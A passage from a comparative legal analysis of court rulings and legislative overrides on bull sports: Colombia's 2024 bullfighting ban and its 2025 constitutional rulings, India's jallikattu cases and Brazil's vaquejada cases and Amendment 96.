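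Meanwhile the court became stricter about other practices. In 2022 it held that sport fishing breached the duty to protect animals from cruelty. In Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-142 de 2023* (2023), which concerned a *corraleja* in the town of Zambrano, it saw a gap in the legal protection of animals and required the rules on cultural events to protect them as far as possible. By then the case law recognised four grounds for limiting the duty towards animals: freedom of religion, people's eating habits, medical research and cultural expression.

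### Three years to stop

Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 2385 de 2024* (2024), which became law on 22 July, bans bullfights, fights on horseback, fights with young bulls and calves, and the testing of cattle for the ring. The ban takes effect in July 2027, three years after the law came into force. Congress presented it as a contribution to a cultural change based on respect for animal life, so culture was now also a reason against bullfighting.

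Until 2027, promoters may hold the events only where there is an unbroken local tradition, on the usual dates, and without public money for facilities or the events. These conditions largely repeat those of 2010. The ministries of culture and the environment had two months to write rules based on the highest standards of animal welfare. Where bull events are on the national list of intangible heritage, only artistic elements that involve no mistreatment, such as the costume, may stay there.

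A transition protects people who chose their trade when it was legal. The law also provides for programmes to help those who live mainly from bullfighting find other work. Catalonia had used a shorter transition of about 17 months, with compensation, and the hatcheries in the German chick case had a transition with no fixed end. Compensation makes up for a loss after it happens, while a transition lets people avoid some of it. However, animals continue to die during the transition.

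Colombia's three-year transition to a bullfighting ban is short for breeders. In Spain, bulls in a full bullfight are at least four years old. If Colombian breeders follow the same practice, a calf born when the law passed will still be too young for a full bullfight when the ban begins, though it could appear in a fight for young bulls before then. Supporters of bullfighting want Congress to lengthen the transition. The time bulls take to mature is a reason to add about a year, but not to give the industry time to keep breeding for the ring.

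### Equal treatment

The law originally left out horseback parades, *coleo*, *corralejas* and cockfights. These exclusions were its weakest part, because bulls also suffer in *corralejas* and cockfights also kill animals.

In September 2025, in C-374/25, Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld the ban on bullfighting and struck down the permission for *coleo*, *corralejas* and cockfights. World Animal Protection, a campaign group, lists *corralejas* among the events that the 2024 law prohibits, but they were not prohibited until this ruling.

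Two citizens, Bernardo Henao and Joan Sebastián Moreno, had meanwhile challenged the ban as unequal. Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-429 de 2025* (2025) reports their argument that the law created "castes" of animals by protecting the bull in a bullfight but not in a *corraleja*. They also argued that the law discriminated against people who love bullfighting, since all these events have roots in some part of the country. The inspector general, who gives an opinion in such cases, replied that the right to equality applies only to people, and that animals cannot claim it even against each other.

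On 15 October 2025 the court declined to rule on the merits because its decision in C-374/25 had removed the difference in treatment. All the events except the horse parades were now banned, and the claimants had not explained why the parades were comparable to killing a bull.

People who attack a ban often point to a similar practice that the law still allows. In Germany in 2002, the exceptions for hunting helped the Muslim butcher obtain his own exemption. The Belgian applicants made the same comparison without success. Colombia instead removed the inconsistency by giving cocks the protection that bulls already had. Equality requires only that the law treat like cases alike. To decide whether to ban both practices or allow both, a court needs a view of how much the animals' suffering counts.

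Colombia's Congress could still try to reverse the ban, as legislatures in India and Brazil did when courts stopped their bull sports. Unlike the Spanish parliament, it would face a ruling by the Colombian court that a statute permitting cockfights and *corralejas* is unconstitutional. A new statute permitting bullfights would be open to the same objection unless Congress first amended the constitution.

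## Bull sports restored after court bans in India and Brazil

The supreme courts of India and Brazil stopped popular bull sports in 2014 and 2016, but legislators in both countries had made them legal again by mid-2017. Both courts upheld the new laws when opponents challenged them, though Brazil's court attached conditions. A change of statute or constitution that reverses the effect of a court ruling is a constitutional override.

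### Jallikattu and the duties in India's constitution

In jallikattu, organisers in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu release a bull through a narrow gate into an arena, where people on foot try to hang on to its hump. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Animal Welfare Board of India vs A. Nagaraja & Ors* (2014), the name comes from the coins that people used to tie to the bull's horns. Villages hold the events after the harvest in January and February, and sometimes at temple festivals. Bulls mostly flee threats rather than attack, and the sport exploits this instinct.

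Two articles of India's constitution concern animals. Article 48 directs the state to organise farming on scientific lines, preserve and improve breeds, and prohibit the slaughter of cows, calves and other milk and draught cattle. Article 51A lists citizens' duties, which include having compassion for living creatures and developing humanism. As with a German state objective, neither article gives anyone a right to sue.

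The enforceable rules are in India's Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act of 1960. Section 3 requires anyone in charge of an animal to ensure its well-being and prevent unnecessary pain. Section 11 makes it an offence to cause such pain, or to incite an animal to fight solely for entertainment. The fine for a first offence is between 10 and 50 rupees, less than a dollar.

### The 2014 ban

Inspectors from the Animal Welfare Board of India, a public body, attended three jallikattu events in January 2013. They reported that people had stabbed, beaten and mutilated bulls and denied them food and water. One bull died and many others were injured. This happened even though Tamil Nadu had regulated the sport by statute since 2009.

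On 7 May 2014 two judges banned both jallikattu and the bullock cart races of Maharashtra, a state in western India. They reasoned as follows:

1. Because the 1960 Act exists to protect animals, judges must start from the animals' interests and depart from them only for human necessity.
2. The exceptions in the Act, such as experiments and killing for food, rest on necessity. Entertainment does not, so the suffering in these sports is unnecessary and breaches sections 3 and 11.
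3. The duties in Article 51A are the "magna carta of animal rights", and judges must read the Act in their light. Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, also covers animal life, and an animal's life has a worth beyond its use to people.
4. Tamil tradition is to worship the bull, not to overpower it. Even a genuine tradition would have to give way to the Act.
5. Tamil Nadu's 2009 statute is void because it conflicts with a statute of the national parliament.

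The third step attracted the most attention because it seemed to give animals constitutional rights, but the judges wrote only that the rights in the Act "have to be elevated" to fundamental rights. They based the ban itself on sections 3 and 11, so a legislature with the power to amend the Act could reverse the ruling without changing the constitution.

### How three states brought the sports back

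In January 2016 the national government issued an executive notification to restore the sports, but the Supreme Court suspended it within days. In November the court refused to review its 2014 judgment. In the next harvest season, in January 2017, huge crowds occupied Marina Beach in Chennai, the capital of Tamil Nadu, to demand the return of jallikattu. The state assembly passed an amendment to the 1960 Act within days.

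A state can do this because India's constitution lets both parliament and the states legislate on cruelty to animals. A state law that conflicts with a national one is valid in that state if the President assents to it. Tamil Nadu obtained this assent, as did Maharashtra for its cart races and Karnataka for *kambala*, a race with male buffaloes.

Tamil Nadu's amendment permits jallikattu on days the government chooses between January and May, and adds it to the exceptions in section 11. It also exempts from the whole Act any jallikattu held to follow and promote tradition. Maharashtra's stricter exemption applies only if organisers keep to the conditions and cause the animals no pain or suffering that the Act forbids. Offenders risk a fine of up to 500,000 rupees or three years in prison.

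The details are in separate rules. In Tamil Nadu, these require an examination of every bull, a yard where the bulls wait, and a gallery that keeps spectators away from them. They forbid beating the bulls, poking them with sharp objects, twisting their tails or putting chilli powder in their eyes.

Opponents challenged the amendments in the Supreme Court. They included the Animal Welfare Board, whose inspectors had supplied the evidence for the ban, but during the hearings the Board switched to defending the amendments. Anjali Sharma, a lawyer and member of the Board, continued its petition alone.

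### Why the 2023 bench treated the sport as a different activity

A Constitution Bench, a five-judge panel for important constitutional questions, dismissed the challenges in *Animal Welfare Board of India v. Union of India* on 18 May 2023. Bose (2023) wrote the opinion for all five judges.

In India a legislature may not simply declare a judgment wrong, but it may change the law or the circumstances on which the judgment rested. The petitioners argued that the three states had simply declared the judgment wrong, because their amendments legalised the sports by name without removing the cruelty that the court had found. Bose partly agreed, reasoning that the amendments alone would have been invalid because their text lays down no procedure for holding the events.

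The five judges upheld the amendments because of the rules. Indian courts treat rules made under a statute as part of it, and the judges concluded that the amendments and rules together changed how people hold the sports, so that they would no longer breach sections 3 and 11 once officials put the rules into practice. The judges accepted that the 2014 bench had been right about jallikattu as people practised it then. They found that the states had removed a large part of the bulls' pain, but did not claim that the bulls would now feel none.

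The 2023 ruling is weak on evidence. In 2014 the judges had inspectors' reports of what happened at the events, but in 2023 they relied largely on the text of the new rules to find that jallikattu had changed. When the petitioners objected that people might ignore the rules, the judges replied that courts cannot strike down a law for fear that people will disobey it. That principle is sound, but the 2013 inspectors had found cruelty at events that a state law already regulated. Bose also counts a Karnataka notification among the new safeguards, although he dates it to December 2015, more than a year before that state's amendment. The bench did order district officials to enforce the rules strictly.

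The bench also departed from the 2014 reasoning on necessity. It pointed out that the Act lets people use bulls to carry loads although other transport exists, that the law allows horse racing, which must also cause some pain, and that people could live without meat. It therefore focused on the degree of suffering and left the legislature to weigh that against human benefit. Such comparisons, which had helped the Muslim butcher against the state in Germany, here helped the state against animal advocates.

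### Who decides what Tamil culture is

Both sides quoted ancient texts and modern literature on whether jallikattu was part of Tamil culture. The 2014 judges had decided that it was not, but the 2023 bench thought they had lacked the material for that finding. The 2023 bench was satisfied that people in Tamil Nadu had practised jallikattu for at least a few centuries. It held that a court could not carry out the religious, cultural and social analysis needed to decide whether this made the sport an integral part of Tamil culture, and it accepted the state legislature's view that jallikattu was part of that culture.

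This gave the organisers only limited help, because the court added that a tradition that breaks the law is still illegal. Jallikattu remained legal because the states had amended the Act. In Spain, by contrast, the national parliament's declaration that bullfighting is heritage was enough to defeat a regional ban.

Tamil Nadu also claimed that the sport ensures the survival of native breeds, which would have linked its amendment to Article 48. The judges rejected this and held that the amendment was in substance a law on cruelty to animals.

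### Why a bull cannot invoke Article 14

The petitioners wanted the court to turn the human duties in the 1960 Act and Article 51A into rights for animals. They cited the Uttarakhand High Court, which had treated animals as legal persons, and Ecuador's Constitutional Court, which had recognized animal rights. The states did not directly deny that animals could have rights, but argued that legislatures should define those rights.

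The bench agreed with the states. No Indian precedent gave animals fundamental rights, and the judges read the 2014 passage on elevating animals' rights as a suggestion to lawmakers. Article 21 protects every "person", and they thought it would be "judicial adventurism" to extend it to bulls. Bose doubted that taking a stray bull off the street against its will would be grounds for habeas corpus, the remedy Ecuador's court had considered for a monkey.

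For the same reason, an animal cannot invoke Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law and which Indian courts also use to strike down arbitrary statutes. But a human being or an organisation can invoke it on animals' behalf, as Anjali Sharma did. She could therefore challenge the amendments even though they did not harm her. German rules on standing would normally have prevented such a challenge.

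The lack of a right affected how closely the judges reviewed the amendments. They asked whether the amendments were arbitrary and found it rational to treat these sports separately. They did not apply the proportionality test, so nobody had to show that a milder form of the sport was impossible. The bench held in one sentence that the amendments did not conflict with the duty of compassion in Article 51A.

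### Vaquejada and Brazil's ban on cruelty

Article 225 of Brazil's constitution requires the state to protect animals and plants and prohibits, as the law provides, practices that subject animals to cruelty. Article 215 guarantees cultural rights and requires the state to protect popular, Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian culture.

The two articles came into conflict over vaquejada, a sport from the north-east of the country. Vieira (2026), in *A tensão constitucional entre a proteção animal e as manifestações culturais*, describes it as a contest in which two riders bring down a bull by its tail within a marked strip. It grew out of cowhands' work rounding up and sorting cattle, and became a public spectacle in the nineteenth century.

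Brazil's Supreme Federal Court had applied the cruelty ban to other traditions before it ruled on vaquejada. In 1997 it ruled against the *farra do boi*, a festival in which crowds chase and torment an ox, and it later struck down several state laws that permitted cockfights. On 6 October 2016, in case ADI 4983, it voted six to five to strike down a Ceará state law that regulated vaquejada as a sport and cultural activity.

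Marco Aurélio Mello, who wrote the leading opinion, relied on veterinary reports of broken legs, torn ligaments and blood vessels, and tails that riders had dislocated or torn off, as well as injuries to the horses. This evidence mattered because it linked the injuries to the pull and the fall, which are the point of the contest, rather than to abuses that an organiser could remove. The majority held that the state must promote culture within the limits of the cruelty ban.

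The five dissenters wanted to reconcile culture and animal protection through regulation. One of them, Edson Fachin, argued that vaquejada reproduces a skill that rural people use at work, and that judges should not view it only from an urban perspective.

### Thirteen days to a constitutional amendment

Thirteen days after the ruling, before the court had published its judgment, Senator Otto Alencar proposed a constitutional amendment. In November 2016 Congress also passed Law 13.364, which declared rodeo and vaquejada part of the national heritage. The law originally had no provisions on the animals' welfare.

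The statute alone would have been a weak defence. Toffoli (2024), who dissented in 2016 and was the reporting judge in the later cases, explains that when Congress contradicts the court by an ordinary statute, judges presume that the statute is unconstitutional, and Congress has to show why the earlier ruling should no longer hold. A constitutional amendment, he adds, changes the text that the judges apply.

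Brazil's Congress adopted Amendment 96 on 6 June 2017. It added a paragraph to Article 225 under which sports that use animals are not considered cruel if they are cultural expressions, registered as Brazilian intangible heritage, and regulated by a specific law that ensures the animals' welfare.

Alencar's explanatory statement had referred to practices that demonstrably do not subject animals to cruelty, which would first require proof that a sport is not cruel. The adopted text instead defines any sport that meets its conditions as not cruel. Vieira observes that the amendment does not deny that the animals may suffer.

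### Whether Congress may redefine cruelty

An animal protection network and the Prosecutor General challenged the amendment in two cases, ADI 5728 and ADI 5772. The network could sue because the court had relaxed an old rule that let only professional and business associations bring such cases.

Article 60 of Brazil's constitution forbids amendments that tend to abolish certain basic features, including individual rights and guarantees. Lawyers call these provisions *cláusulas pétreas*, clauses set in stone. The challengers argued that a healthy environment is a fundamental right, that the cruelty ban is part of that right, and that Congress had deprived the ban of effect by declaring cruel sports not cruel.

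The court unanimously dismissed ADI 5728 in March 2025. Toffoli agreed with the challengers that the cruelty ban can fall under Article 60, and that judges must respect the ban even where the suffering has no effect on the environment. But he thought that Article 60 protects only the core of a right, and that judges should interpret it narrowly because three fifths of each chamber must approve an amendment twice. Cultural rights have the same protection. In his view, the amendment left the core of the cruelty ban intact because it covers only sports whose rules ensure the animals' welfare.

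Moraes, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 5.772*, went further and held that the cruelty ban is not an individual right, so Article 60 does not protect it. If Congress tried to repeal the ban altogether, a court could stop it on Toffoli's reasoning but probably not on Moraes's.

Both judges defended the override as a legitimate reply to the court. They argued that a ruling of the Supreme Federal Court is only provisionally final and ends one round of a debate between the institutions. Moraes cited four amendments to the United States constitution that also reversed court rulings, including the one that allowed a federal income tax. The comparison supports reversing a ruling by amendment, but it does not show that this amendment complied with Article 60. Silva and Diogo, in *ADI 5728 and the Undermining of Animal Dignity*, criticise the ruling as an ethical and legal setback.

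### The condition that divided the court

The justices were no longer unanimous on whether Congress had met the amendment's third condition. In 2019 Congress had added welfare rules to Law 13.364. Organisers must provide water, food and a place to rest, prevent injuries and supply veterinary care, fit the bulls with tail protectors, and lay at least 40 centimetres of washed sand where the bulls fall. The law leaves all further rules, and the penalties for breaking them, to private associations recognised by the agriculture ministry.

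Dino (2025) considered this insufficient. The constitution requires a specific law that ensures welfare, and in his view Congress had passed that task to the people who run the sport. Barroso, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 5.772*, agreed. He had voted against vaquejada in 2016 and maintained that protecting animals from cruelty is a constitutional value of its own. He added that Brazilian law was close to recognising that animals have a right not to be mistreated.

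Zanin (2025) took a middle position. He read the 2019 requirements as a minimum that binds organisers directly, whatever the private associations decide, and thought officials could demand more where the animals needed it. He also argued that a ban would drive a deeply rooted practice underground, where it would go unsupervised.

| Opinion | Does the law meet the condition? | Proposed result |
|---|---|---|
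| Toffoli, joined by Gilmar Mendes | Yes | Dismiss the challenge |
| Dino, joined by Moraes and Barroso | No | Until Congress passes a proper law, vaquejada may continue, but the ministry must approve or reject the associations' rules within 90 days, and the environmental crimes act governs penalties |
| Zanin | Yes, if each event meets at least the statutory minimum | Events that fall short are illegal, and those responsible can face prosecution for mistreating animals |

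The court decided ADI 5772 in 2026. Vieira reports that it upheld the statutes on condition that organisers comply with the minimum welfare rules, which matches Zanin's proposal.

Dino's reading of "specific law" was better. The law sets four short requirements for a sport in which riders throw cattle to the ground, which is weak support for the claim that it ensures welfare. Toffoli had relied on that welfare condition to argue that the amendment left the cruelty ban intact. Zanin's solution fixes part of the problem, because it gives prosecutors a standard that the associations cannot lower.

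If an event is lawful only when it actually protects the animals, their injuries may also become an issue in court again. A prosecutor can show that a particular bull broke a leg or lost its tail despite the tail protector and the sand. If studies found such injuries at well-run events too, organisers would struggle to argue that they had met the condition. But judges would hesitate to conclude that no vaquejada can meet it, since that would make the amendment useless for the sport it was written for.

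The welfare condition also limits how far Congress can extend the exception. Toffoli distinguished vaquejada from cockfights, in which the birds are meant to kill or die, and from the *farra do boi*, which involves no skill or training. Registering cockfights as heritage would not qualify them for the exception, because no law can ensure the welfare of birds in a fight to the death.

### Animal sacrifice without an override

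In 2019, in case RE 494.601, the Supreme Federal Court upheld a law of the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul that allows followers of Afro-Brazilian religions such as Candomblé to slaughter animals in their rites, provided they do so without excess or cruelty. The practice therefore did not need a constitutional amendment. Fachin, who had dissented in the 2016 vaquejada case, wrote the judgment.

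Toffoli cites this ruling in favour of vaquejada, because rites are also expressions of culture. But the cases differ, since believers can also invoke freedom of religion and the state law kept the cruelty ban in force for them. The 2016 majority could not have imposed a similar proviso on vaquejada, because it regarded the sport itself as cruel. Because the cruelty ban still applies to sacrifice, the sacrifice ruling does not depend on Amendment 96, which covers only sports. The proviso does not settle whether cutting the throat of a conscious animal is cruel, a question that European courts and parliaments have disputed.

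### Two ways to reverse a ruling

India's court ban was based on a statute, so state legislatures could undo it by amending that statute with the President's assent. Brazil's Congress had to amend the constitution, because the ruling there was based on it, and this required a three-fifths vote in both chambers.

How each country restored its bull sport also affects what opponents can still prove. According to the Indian judges, cruelty means what it meant in 2014, but jallikattu no longer qualifies because the states changed how people hold it. New inspections could undermine that conclusion. In Brazil, the sport is still the one the court found cruel in 2016, with sand and tail protectors added, but the constitution now provides that it does not count as cruel. Evidence of injury there can make a particular event unlawful but is unlikely to restore the general ban.

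In practice the contrast is less sharp, because Tamil Nadu changed the law as well as the facts. Its amendment exempts traditional jallikattu from the 1960 Act altogether. An owner who can prove that someone broke a bull's tail in the arena may therefore have to rely on the state's rules instead of the Act. The Indian judges described the amendment as reducing cruelty, but did not explain why a sport that no longer breaches the Act needs an exemption from it.
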